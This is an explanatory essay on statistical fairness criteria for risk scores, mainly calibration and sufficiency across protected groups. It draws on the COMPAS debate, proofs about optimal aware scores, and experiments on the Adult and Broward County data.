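# Why a Risk Score That Uses a Protected Attribute Can Still Be Calibrated Across Groups

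## Risk scores, protected attributes and calibration within groups

A risk score is a number that indicates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or facing a new arrest. Banks use risk scores to decide who gets credit, judges consult them when deciding whom to release before trial, and doctors use them to choose whom to test or treat. The most disputed inputs to these scores are protected attributes. These are characteristics, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination or which many people regard as morally suspect grounds for a decision. When a protected attribute helps to predict the outcome, adding it can make the score more accurate. Two people with otherwise identical records can then receive different scores because one is a man and the other a woman.

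A risk score that uses a protected attribute can still be calibrated within groups, and so pass one of the oldest and best known of the tests of fairness between groups that statisticians have proposed since the 1960s. This complicates the question of whether such a score is discriminatory, though many people would say it is without further argument. Stating the test exactly requires a little probability.

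### Scores, cutoffs and conditional probability

Y is the outcome, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if not; A is the protected attribute; X is everything else on record about the person (the features); and R is the score. A can also represent several attributes at once, with one value for each combination of, say, race and sex.

A score need not be a probability, or even come from data. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who classifies everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes uses a cutoff to turn that score into a yes-or-no decision. The actual rate of diabetes among people of each height and weight would be a better score for this purpose.

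That rate is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing among the cases where another holds. For example, the probability of diabetes among people who are 1.76 metres tall and weigh 68 kilograms is written P(Y = 1 | X = x). A conditional expectation, E[Y | X = x], is an average over the same cases, like the average college grade of students who scored 600 on an entrance test. The two are equal when the outcome is coded 0 or 1. If 30 of 100 people with that height and weight have diabetes, the average of Y among them is 0.3, and so is the probability. The optimal score assigns this value to each combination of the information used, and no other score based on the same information has a smaller average squared error.

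Later arguments rely mostly on conditional independence. Two variables U and V are conditionally independent given a third variable W, written U ⊥ V | W, if learning one of them doesn't help predict the other once W is known. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better, but among children of the same age, shoe size doesn't help predict reading ability.

The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification* gives a credit example in which a lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A loan to someone with default probability p then makes money on average only if 1 − p is greater than 6p, so the lender should approve applicants whose risk is below one in seven and refuse the rest. Some of the people it refuses would have repaid, and these are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of all people without the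 outcome (here, default) whom the rule flags as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule classifies as low risk. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

### Four criteria

Independence, R ⊥ A, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group, so a single cutoff places the same share of each group above it. The criterion does not involve the outcome, which is both its appeal and its weakness. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies independence but builds up a record of poor performance for the group it chose from carelessly.

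Separation, R ⊥ A | Y, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For example, among people who later default, black and white borrowers must have the same distribution of scores, and likewise among people who repay. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Defenders of separation care about who is harmed by the mistakes.

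Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, exchanges the roles of score and outcome. Among people with the same score, the outcome must be equally common in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) for all groups a and b and every score r.

If a score satisfies sufficiency, knowing a person's group as well as their score does not help predict the outcome. Sufficiency, which compares groups among people with the same score, is easy to confuse with separation, which compares groups among people with the same outcome. When groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome), an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both.

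Group calibration adds a demand about the number itself:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every group a and every score r.

If a score is calibrated within groups, 30 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Calibration in the population as a whole is a much weaker property. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.3, half from each of two groups, and 300 of them default. The score is calibrated overall at that value even if 200 of the defaulters come from one group and 100 from the other, which makes the true rates 40 and 20 percent. Calibration of either kind describes the people who share a score collectively and does not determine any one individual's chances.

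Group calibration implies sufficiency, because if the outcome rate at score r equals r in every group, it is the same in every group. But a sufficient score need not be calibrated. Suppose a credit score runs from 1 to 10, 20 percent of people with a score of 7 default in every racial group, and the default rate at each other score is also the same across groups. The score is sufficient, but it is not calibrated because 7 is not a probability.

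The remedy is to rename the values. Replace each score r by the outcome rate found at that score,

ℓ(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a).

In general, this recipe would need a separate conversion table for each group. Under sufficiency, a given score has the same outcome rate in every group, so one table works for all of them. A score of 7, for example, becomes 0.2 in every group, and the new score is calibrated within each group. If two old scores have the same outcome rate, say 6 and 7 both at 20 percent, the table merges them. The default rate for the merged score is still 20 percent in each group, however the group's members were divided between 6 and 7. *Classification* proves this formally and concludes that sufficiency and calibration within groups are essentially equivalent. Some writers call both criteria "calibration", which is harmless in most contexts but confusing in a few.

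### From the SAT to COMPAS

Sufficiency is older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how standardised tests came under scrutiny as soon as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by larger employers and federally funded institutions. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT college entrance test, supplied the first quantitative definition of test bias. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defines a test as biased against or in favour of a subgroup if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". Cleary (1968) followed with a journal article on predicting grades.

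Cleary compared the line that best predicts college grades from test scores among black students with the corresponding line among white students. If the lines coincide, knowing a student's race does not improve the prediction once the score is known. This is a linear version of sufficiency, for an outcome with many values. Cleary studied three integrated colleges and identified the black students using an admissions office, a list kept by the NAACP (the civil rights organisation) and class photographs. She found no significant difference between the lines at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college, black students' grades were lower than their scores predicted, which many people had not expected. Three colleges are too few to support a general claim, but Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found the same overprediction. They also note that the grades might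 be more biased than the test scores, which comparing prediction lines cannot rule out.

Others soon objected that equal prediction was the wrong thing to want. The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness belongs to the use of a test and not to the test itself, and proposed that the number of people selected from each group should stand in the same ratio to the number who would succeed. In the same year Richard Darlington put the rival ideas into one notation. Let ρ(A,Y) be the correlation between group and outcome, ρ(R,Y) the correlation between score and outcome, and ρ(A,R) the correlation between group and score. Each conception of fairness then dictates a value for the last of these:

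- Cleary's criterion: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y)
- Thorndike's criterion: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y)
- the correlational form of separation: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y)
- independence: ρ(A,R) = 0

If group and outcome correlate at 0.2 and the test predicts the outcome with a correlation of 0.5, a fair test should correlate with group at 0.4 according to Cleary, 0.2 according to Thorndike, 0.1 under separation and 0 under independence. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ. As predictive power falls, Cleary's criterion requires a stronger correlation between score and group, while separation requires a weaker one. Below a predictive correlation of 0.2 in this example, Cleary's formula gives a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Cleary's criterion and separation can be translated into correlations only for variables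 with a joint normal distribution, which a two-valued group label cannot have, so the formulas are more useful for showing how the criteria disagree than for applying them. Darlington thought the disagreement rested on a choice about how to balance accuracy and social aims, which statistics could not settle. Research on formal definitions of test fairness had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, without agreement.

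The same disagreement came back in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that accused a tool called COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Northpointe, a private company, sold COMPAS to courts and corrections departments, which used it to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Its 137 questions did not include race. Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, told the reporters that it is hard to build such a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

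In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica checked two years of records for 7,214 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48 percent of white defendants had been labeled low risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. COMPAS therefore violated separation, as defined above, by a wide margin.

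Northpointe, since renamed equivant, rejected the charge outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk label had about the same predictive value for both races. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, then sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that the reporters had ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests, and applied those standards to 5,278 of the same defendants. Following a procedure recognisable as Cleary's, they predicted rearrest from the COMPAS score, added race, and found that neither the slope nor the starting level of the relationship differed significantly between black and white defendants.

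ProPublica had also run a regression. It predicted the score from race, later reoffending, criminal history, age and sex, and found black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. This tests whether people who behaved alike received different scores, which is close to testing for separation. Flores and colleagues thought the regression was backwards because the score comes before the offence, and it would be if the aim were to forecast. ProPublica compared the scores of people with the same outcome, while Flores and colleagues compared the outcomes of people with the same score. Both could be right about the numbers, and largely they were. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted a commentator who made a similar point, that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

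COMPAS did not use race, but the defence of it in 2016 based on predictive values would also have applied to a score that did. Suppose a court adopts a tool that uses sex, and that a man and a woman with the same criminal record and the same answers to every question receive scores of 0.4 and 0.25. Suppose also that 40 percent of all men with a score of 0.4 reoffend, as do 40 percent of all women with that score, and that the reoffending rate for each sex also equals the score at every other value. Once a judge knows the score, the defendant's sex gives no further information about the risk. The tool is therefore sufficient and calibrated by group, even though the man would have scored 0.25 if he had been recorded as a woman. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that the optimal score based on both the features and the protected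 attribute, E[Y | X, A], always satisfies both criteria. A score can therefore use race or sex in a way that changes individual people's scores, and still pass a test of whether race or sex helps predict the outcome once the score is known.

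## The proof that the best possible score is calibrated in every group

The optimal aware score is R = E[Y | X, A], the outcome rate among people with the same features X and group A. R has the smallest average squared error and is calibrated within every group. Both claims can be proved in a few lines and checked by hand using an imaginary lender with 400 borrowers.

The population consists of 400 borrowers in two groups, a and b. In each group, 100 borrowers have missed a payment before (X = 1) and 100 have not (X = 0). Because these are all the borrowers in the population, the default rates below are the true probabilities.

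| Group | X | Borrowers | Defaults | Aware score | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| a | 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The aware score is the default rate in each row. The blind score, E[Y | X], does not use the group. Of the 200 borrowers with a clean record, 40 default, so all 200 get a score of 0.2.

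### Why no other score has a smaller squared error

Let S be any rival score computed from X and A. Its error Y − S is the sum of Y − R and R − S, so squaring and averaging gives

E[(Y − S)²] = E[(Y − R)²] + 2 E[(Y − R)(R − S)] + E[(R − S)²].

The middle term is zero. Within one row of the table, R and S are fixed numbers, so R − S is a constant, while Y − R averages to zero because R is the row's own average. The product therefore averages to zero in every row, which leaves

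E[(Y − S)²] = E[(Y − R)²] + E[(R − S)²].

The first term does not depend on S. The second term is zero if S equals R and positive if the two scores differ for any nonzero share of people, so R has the smallest error. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls the first term refinement loss, the error that remains even with the best use of the available information.

For a yes-or-no outcome, refinement loss is the average of R(1 − R). The lender's four rows contribute 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.25, which average 0.19. The blind score is off by 0.1 in every row, which adds 0.01 and brings its error to 0.20. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that, under squared error, leaving out the protected attribute increases the error by the variance of the aware score among people with the same features, averaged over the population. Here the increase is 5 percent of the blind score's error.

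### The proof in three equalities

The proof that the outcome rate at each value of R equals that value in every group is a single line:

E[Y | R, A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | R, A ] = E[ R | R, A ] = R.

The first equality uses the tower property of conditional expectation. The average over a large pool equals the average of the averages in the smaller pools that make it up, weighted by their sizes. For example, a head teacher can work out the average height of a school's pupils from the average height and number of pupils in each class. In the proof, a small pool contains the people with one combination of X and A, and a large pool contains the people with one combination of score and group. The property requires every small pool to lie entirely inside one large pool, which holds because X and A together determine both the score and the group.

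The second equality holds because R is defined as the inner average E[Y | X, A]. The third holds because if everyone in a pool has the same score, their average score is that score.

In the lender's table, each combination of group and score contains only one row, so the tower property averages over just that row. A real credit file has thousands of combinations of features. The members of group a with a score of 0.3 might include young people with short credit histories and older people with long histories and one bad year. Each of these combinations has a default rate of 0.3, so any mixture of them does too.

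This result is informative, although Tasche concedes that it looks like a tautology at first glance. The score gives the same value to people who differ in many recorded ways, and so discards most of the information in their files. The proof shows that none of the discarded information, including the person's group, would have helped to predict the outcome.

The score still depends on the group. A borrower who has missed a payment gets 0.3 in group a and 0.5 in group b. A test of group calibration compares the group a borrowers who score 0.3 with the group b borrowers who score 0.3, all of whom have clean records, rather than with the group b borrowers who have also missed a payment. Thirty percent of the borrowers in each set default, so the score passes. The test doesn't support the objection that a clean record in group b earns the same score as a missed payment in group a.

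Nothing in the proof depends on A being race or sex. *Classification* states the result for any group that can be defined from the inputs. If X now stands for everything the score uses, and G is any set of input values, then

P(Y = 1 | R = r, X ∈ G) = r.

*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) proves the same result for insurance premiums and every feature used to set them. An optimal score that uses age, sex, postcode and payment history is therefore calibrated for women, for people over 60, and for women over 60 in a single postcode.

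The score is optimal only for the inputs it uses, so the guarantee doesn't extend to groups that those inputs fail to identify. Suppose half of the borrowers in group a with a missed payment are caring for a sick relative, which the lender does not record. If 40 percent of these carers default, compared with 20 percent of the others, all of them still get a score of 0.3, which is ten percentage points too low for the carers. No better way of processing the same inputs would fix this.

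### When a score that leaves out the attribute is still calibrated

The blind score is the best possible score that uses only X, so it is calibrated for any group that can be defined from X, such as borrowers with a missed payment. But it is not calibrated for groups a and b. Among borrowers with a blind score of 0.2, 10 percent of those in group a default, compared with 30 percent of those in group b. At a score of 0.4, the rates are 30 and 50 percent.

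The proof breaks down because borrowers with the same X can belong to different groups, so the pools defined by X no longer fit inside the pools defined by score and group. Using the finer pools defined by both X and A still works, but with B for the blind score it gives only

E[Y | B, A] = E[R | B, A],

the average aware score in each pool, which generally differs from B. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out what follows in practice: a decision maker who cares about the outcome and can observe the group has an incentive to treat the groups differently. Once this lender knows that an applicant with a blind score of 0.2 belongs to group a, its best estimate of the risk is 0.1.

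The blind score is calibrated in every group if group membership adds nothing to the prediction once X is known, because the blind and aware scores are then identical. The groups may still have different base rates. Suppose that, in both groups, 20 percent of borrowers with a clean record default, as do 40 percent of those with a missed payment. If 20 percent of group a and 80 percent of group b have missed a payment, the base rates are 24 percent in group a and 36 percent in group b, and the blind score is calibrated in both.

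It also passes if X reveals the group, because adding A to the inputs then adds no information, so E[Y | X] and E[Y | X, A] are the same. *Classification* calls this redundant encoding and argues that it is common in large datasets. For example, when the chapter was written, women in the United States were slightly more likely than men to visit pinterest.com. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many weak clues, and together they can identify it quite accurately. Photographs of the retina also reveal sex with very high accuracy. If a developer deletes the attribute from data like these, a flexible learning method can reconstruct it from the other features and produce essentially the same scores.

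Suppose the lender buys browsing histories that identify each borrower's group with certainty. The optimal score that leaves out A then returns to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. It passes the calibration test because it again gives different scores, 0.3 and 0.5, to two borrowers who have each missed a payment. Deleting A therefore doesn't resolve the objection that the aware score treats these two borrowers differently.

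Most proxies are less reliable than that. Suppose the histories indicate the right group for 90 percent of borrowers in every row and are otherwise useless for predicting default. The optimal score for clean-record borrowers who appear to belong to group a is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Members of group a with this score default at a rate of 10 percent, and members of group b at 30 percent. Browsing histories reduce the average gap between a borrower's score and the default rate of people with that score in the same group from 10 percentage points to 3.6. But while the gap falls to 2 points for borrowers whose browsing matches their group, it rises to 18 points for the tenth whose browsing doesn't. Liu and colleagues prove that the average gap must be small if the group adds little information once X is known, and give a similar bound for an attribute that X predicts closely.

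A blind score can also pass by accident. Suppose the default rates among clean-record borrowers are 20 percent in group a and 40 percent in group b, and that among borrowers with a missed payment they are the other way round. Every blind score is then 0.3. Each group defaults at 30 percent overall, so the blind score is calibrated in both, although the group matters for predicting every single borrower's risk. (In deriving their first bound, Liu and colleagues equate the blind score's gap with the average difference between the blind and aware scores. Here the gap is 0 and the difference is 0.1, so the gap can be smaller, which leaves the upper bound intact.)

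Denuit and colleagues show that when a premium leaves out an attribute, the only correction that calibrates it in every group depends on that attribute. The exception, which they regard as rare, is when people who pay the same premium already have the same average claims in every group. Since December 2012, European Union law has required insurers to charge otherwise similar men and women the same premium, though insurers may still use genuine risk factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's power. If sex still helps to predict claims among people who pay the same premium, an insurer can't follow this rule and also calibrate its premiums by sex.

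### Outcomes with more than two values

The three equalities hold for any outcome with a finite average, including the amount of money lost on a loan. When Y is 0 or 1, its average determines its whole distribution. For example, if 30 percent of people default, 70 percent do not. Equal averages across groups at each score therefore give full conditional independence, Y ⊥ A | R. They don't guarantee independence when Y is the amount lost, because two sets of loans can have the same average loss but very different distributions of losses.

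Suppose a score gives the expected loss in dollars, and consider the borrowers with a score of 100. In group a, one in ten of them costs the lender $1,000. In group b, one in a hundred costs it $10,000. The average loss is $100 in both groups, so the score is correct on average in each. But the standard deviation of the loss is $300 in group a and about $995 in group b. A member of group a is ten times as likely to cause a loss, and only members of group b cause losses above $1,000. A small lender that one large loss could ruin would still want to know a borrower's group.

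Denuit and colleagues require only equal averages when they define fairness in insurance. This seems reasonable for a large insurer, whose individual gains and losses mostly cancel out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that sufficiency alone would let an insurer charge some customers more than their expected damages because they are willing to pay, provided it did so equally across groups. Calibration rules this out because it requires the premium to equal the expected damages.

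A stronger guarantee requires forecasting the entire distribution of losses. For any amount t, "the loss is at most t" is a yes-or-no outcome, so the same argument applies to P(Y ≤ t | X, A). If the forecast gives this probability for every t, the group adds no information about the loss once the forecast is known. The two kinds of borrower with an expected loss of $100 would then have different forecasts instead of the same score.

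Such a forecast is difficult to check. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) find that many definitions of calibration are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes but differ when there are three or more possible outcomes. The strongest definition, auto-calibration, requires the outcomes that follow a given forecast to have exactly the forecast distribution. One of their examples, with only three possible outcomes, passes six weaker tests but fails this one. For outcomes on a continuous scale, they describe auto-calibration as very difficult, if not impossible, to check. An auditor of expected losses may only be able to compare averages.

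### Calibrated scores that are far from optimal

Scores other than the optimal aware score can also be calibrated in every group. Liu and colleagues prove that E[Y | g(X), A] is calibrated for any function g, however much information g throws away. The proof uses the same three equalities with g(X) in place of X, since this score is optimal for someone who knows only g(X) and the group.

In the extreme case, g discards everything and the score is the group average, E[Y | A]. Everyone in group a gets 0.2 and everyone in group b gets 0.4. These are the groups' actual default rates, so the score is perfectly calibrated in both. Liu and colleagues call this score pathological. A borrower in group b can do nothing to lower their score, because the lender looks only at their group.

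The blind score also gives 0.2 to half of the borrowers and 0.4 to the other half, and it has the same average squared error, 0.20. It uses only payment records, while the group average uses only the borrower's group. Only the group average passes the test of group calibration. If the test instead compares borrowers with and without a missed payment, only the blind score passes. The two scores are equally accurate, so whether they pass depends on which information they use.

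Many other scores lie between the group average and the optimum. Denuit and colleagues describe how to produce them by replacing each value of any score with the outcome rate among people in the same group with that value. The resulting score is always calibrated by group, and its average squared error is no larger than the original's. This procedure turns a coin toss into the group average. It turns the blind score into the optimal aware score because, in this example, the blind score still reveals whether a borrower has missed a payment. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) uses a toy example to show more generally that many more prediction functions are calibrated than match the true average outcome for every combination of features.

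The merging must happen within groups. If the lender rejects everyone with an aware score of 0.3 or more, it rejects 100 members of group a, of whom 30 percent would default, and all 200 members of group b, of whom 40 percent would. Rejection therefore indicates a different risk in each group, even though any given score indicates the same risk in both. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that this generally happens when a decision-maker applies a single cutoff to a calibrated score, even if the score is the true probability. To make the decisions satisfy sufficiency, they construct rules that use group membership and may decide some cases at random.

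A decomposition by Tasche shows why a calibration test can't tell the group average from the optimal score. Let C be the outcome rate given the coarser information that a score S is based on, such as the group alone. Then

E[(Y − S)²] = E[R(1 − R)] + E[(R − C)²] + E[(C − S)²].

The second term is the grouping loss, the accuracy lost by ignoring available information. The third is the error in the numbers assigned to the coarser pools. For the lender's group average, the three terms are 0.19, 0.01 and 0. Comparing scores with outcomes in each group can confirm that the third term is zero, but it doesn't show how large the second is. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), someone who wants to discriminate can exploit this by ignoring information that would distinguish low-risk from high-risk members of a group.

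An auditor with two calibrated scores can tell which is more accurate by checking which varies more. The average squared error of a calibrated score equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the score, where p is the outcome rate in the whole population. For the lender, p is 0.3, so p(1 − p) is 0.21. The aware score has a variance of 0.02 and therefore an error of 0.19, while the group average has a variance of 0.01 and an error of 0.20. Denuit and colleagues note that no calibrated score can vary more than the optimal one based on the same information. But to measure how far a given score falls short, the auditor would have to know how much the optimal score varies, and they can't work that out from outcomes and scores alone.

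## Trained models, error bounds and tests on public data

Lenders don't know the optimal score. They have a model trained on records of old loans, and its scores differ from the true default rates by unknown amounts. The proof of group calibration covers only the true rates, so by itself it guarantees nothing about a trained model. Liu and colleagues extend it with an inequality that limits how much a score can violate calibration and sufficiency. The limit shrinks as the score's average loss approaches that of the optimal aware score.

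### How far a nearly optimal score can miss

Let S be the trained score and R = E[Y | X, A] the optimal aware score. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with that score:

cal(S) = E| S − E[Y | S, A] |.

The sufficiency gap replaces the score with the outcome rate among everyone who has it:

suf(S) = E| E[Y | S] − E[Y | S, A] |.

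A score that is ten percentage points too high for everybody has a calibration gap of 0.1 and a sufficiency gap of zero.

The inequality limits both gaps by the excess risk, which is the average loss of S minus the average loss of R:

max{cal(S), suf(S)} ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ).

The constant κ depends on how steeply the loss rises as a score moves away from the true probability. For squared error, κ is 1. Logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the score gave to the observed outcome. With base-2 logarithms, its κ is about 2.9. The inequality holds for scores produced by any method.

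The proof is short for squared error, where the excess risk equals E[(S − R)²]. Among members of one group who have the same score, the outcome rate is the average of R, so it differs from the score by the average of S − R. Positive and negative errors cancel in that average, so the calibration gap can't exceed the average size of S − R, which can't exceed the root mean square, √(excess risk).

The overall outcome rate at each score is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size. This average minimizes the mean squared distance to the groups' rates, so by this measure they are at least as close to the overall rate as they are to S. The sufficiency gap is therefore also at most √(excess risk). The factor of 4 in Liu and colleagues' sufficiency bound comes from their longer argument.

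The lender's blind score had an excess risk of 0.01. At that excess risk, the published inequality limits each gap to 0.4, and the sharper version limits it to 0.1. Both of the score's gaps are exactly 0.1, so the constant in the sharper version cannot be below 1. The group average has the same excess risk but no gap, which is possible because excess risk only sets an upper limit on the gaps.

Because the limit depends on the square root of the excess risk, an excess risk of 0.01, which is small compared with the optimal score's error of 0.19, still allows scores to be wrong by ten percentage points on average. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would require an excess risk of no more than 0.0001.

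A lender can't measure its excess risk. A lender that records its borrowers' groups will learn more by comparing scores with default rates in each group. The inequality is more useful for explaining why the scores of models trained only for accuracy so often match those rates.

### Where excess risk comes from

Under squared error, the excess risk of a score trained without the protected attribute is the sum of three parts. Let S* be the best score in the family of models that the lender considers, L the average loss, and B the blind score E[Y | X]. Then

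excess risk = [L(S) − L(S*)] + [L(S*) − L(B)] + E[Var(R | X)].

The first part is estimation error from the lender's limited number of records, and it normally shrinks as records accumulate. The second part comes from the limits of the model family, and a more flexible family reduces it. The last part is the error from leaving out A, which neither more borrowers nor a better algorithm can reduce.

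In the lender's example, the whole 0.01 comes from this missing information. Browsing histories that indicate the right group for 90 percent of borrowers reduce the 0.01 to 0.0036, so the gap can be at most 0.06. The actual gap was 0.036.

Including A removes the last part but leaves the other two. Suppose default rates in group b are 30 and 70 percent instead of 30 and 50, and the lender fits a linear model that uses the group but must add the same amount for a missed payment in both groups. The best such model gives scores of 0.05 and 0.35 in group a, and 0.35 and 0.65 in group b. Every score is wrong by five points, so the calibration gap is 0.05 even though the model uses the protected attribute. The sufficiency gap happens to be zero, because 30 percent of borrowers with a score of 0.35 default in both groups.

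The excess risk also depends on the choice of protected attribute, because the benchmark R uses that attribute. The same credit score can have almost no excess risk with respect to sex but a large excess risk with respect to disability.

### Why small groups get weaker guarantees

For a single group a, Liu and colleagues give the limit

2 √(excess risk / (κ · P(A = a))).

Dividing by the group's share of the population makes the limit larger for small groups. (Their printed proof for sufficiency ends with a 4 where the theorem has a 2, but the shorter argument above gives a constant of 1 here too.)

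An average over the population can hide a large error in a small group. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 borrowers belong to a religious minority, and a score is perfect for the other 9,900 but ten percentage points too low for these 100. Its excess risk, the amount by which its average squared error exceeds that of a perfect model, is just 0.0001.

Liu and colleagues also show that these limits have the right form, using an artificial problem in which estimation is the only possible source of error. Each person is a point on a circle. The probability of the outcome rises steadily from 1/4 on one side to 3/4 on the opposite side, and the learner uses n people's records to estimate only the direction in which it rises. A line through the centre divides the circle into two groups, so a person's position reveals their group.

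A learner who gets the direction slightly wrong gives the same score to pairs of points with different true probabilities. Many of these pairs have one point on each side of the line, so the group still helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. The error in the direction and the gap are both typically of order 1/√n, while the excess risk is of order 1/n, so the square root in the inequality is unavoidable. No other method of choosing a score from the same family can reliably achieve a gap of smaller order than 1/√n.

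A second construction places a share p of the population on its own circle, with its own direction. Of n records, only about pn contain information about that direction, so the gap for some group on that circle is of order 1/√(pn). Ignoring constants, 10,000 records give a gap of about 0.01 when everyone shares one circle, but about 0.1 for a group on a circle with 1 percent of the people. Adding 10,000 records from the majority wouldn't reduce the 0.1 gap. This is a worst case. A missed payment usually means something similar in the minority and the majority, so a model can learn about one from the other.

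### Census incomes and Broward County arrests

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Their main dataset, Adult, has 14 features for each of 48,842 people and records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 80 percent of the records, sorted people into ten score bands and plotted each group's share of high earners in each band.

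With all features included, the score was close to calibrated by gender and by race. Leaving out the group attribute made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95 percent confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands for groups defined by age, education, type of employer or weekly hours, and by race and gender together.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient test of whether two groups have the same outcome rate. If 22 of 100 people in one group and 38 of 100 in another have the outcome, the intervals overlap, even though chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 80 tries. The plots therefore rule out little beyond large violations in score bands with many people.

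The experiments that vary the model are more informative. Excess risk is unknown, so the researchers varied factors that should raise or lower it. With more training examples, both the logistic loss and the sufficiency gap fell, and the gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink, which the theory also predicts. Removing features raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap, as did strengthening regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

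The second dataset contains seven features for the 7,214 Broward County defendants in ProPublica's investigation. Here the score was largely calibrated by gender, race and age, though some bands had too few people to tell. The sufficiency gap for race again shrank as the training set grew, but the gap for gender stayed at about 0.03.

Much of that 0.03 could be noise, because the estimate averages absolute differences, so chance differences between groups add up instead of cancelling. If the test set is a fifth of the data, as it was for Adult, each of the eight score bands the researchers used contains about 180 people. With two groups of equal size, chance alone would then produce a measured gap of nearly 0.03 even if the score were perfectly sufficient. The gap would be somewhat smaller with groups of unequal size.

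*Classification* describes a similar test on newer data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The test uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict income in California, Texas and Florida. On records held back from training, the calibration curves for men, women and the three largest racial groups lie very close to the ideal line. The model came from a standard software library, and the test involved no adjustment for fairness. The results are weak evidence of calibration for smaller racial groups, for which the theoretical limits are weakest.

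In the 2019 published version of their paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that group calibration is often a by-product of ordinary training and doesn't need active intervention. Passing a calibration test is therefore less impressive, since a developer who never thought about fairness could easily pass. They add that calibration is a satisfactory criterion only for people already comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in the application at hand.

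### Predicting college performance with and without race

Removing the group attribute made little difference on the Adult dataset, but it can do more harm elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue against "blinding" algorithms to race, using college admissions as their example. They say a college that cares about equity should still use the most accurate prediction available and pursue equity in how it uses that prediction, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups. They find that including race in the prediction can increase both equity and efficiency.

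Both can improve at once in a hypothetical college with 1,000 applicants. Each applicant has either strong test results or strong school grades. Test results predict success better in group a, while grades predict it better in group b.

| Group | Strength | Applicants | Success rate | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Tests | 450 | 80% | 77% |
| a | Grades | 450 | 60% | 61% |
| b | Tests | 50 | 50% | 77% |
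| b | Grades | 50 | 70% | 61% |

Group a dominates the pooled data, so the blind prediction ranks group b's applicants in the wrong order. If a college with 500 places relies on this prediction, it admits everyone with strong tests, including 50 students from group b, and 385 of the 500 succeed. With the aware prediction, it would instead admit the 50 applicants from group b with strong grades, and 395 would succeed. If it then replaced ten students from group a with ten more from group b, it would have 60 students from group b and 392 successes, still more of both than with the blind prediction.

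The benefit depends on the features predicting success differently in the two groups. If race merely raised or lowered everyone's chances by the same amount, a blind prediction might still rank the members of each group correctly, and group-specific cutoffs could account for the difference between the groups.

Evidence from students already in college is weaker but points the same way. *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021) reports on what was then the largest audit of a college AI system. The researchers found no evidence that removing characteristics such as gender, race and family income from a dropout model made its predictions fairer or more accurate. This is a smaller claim than finding that including them helps.

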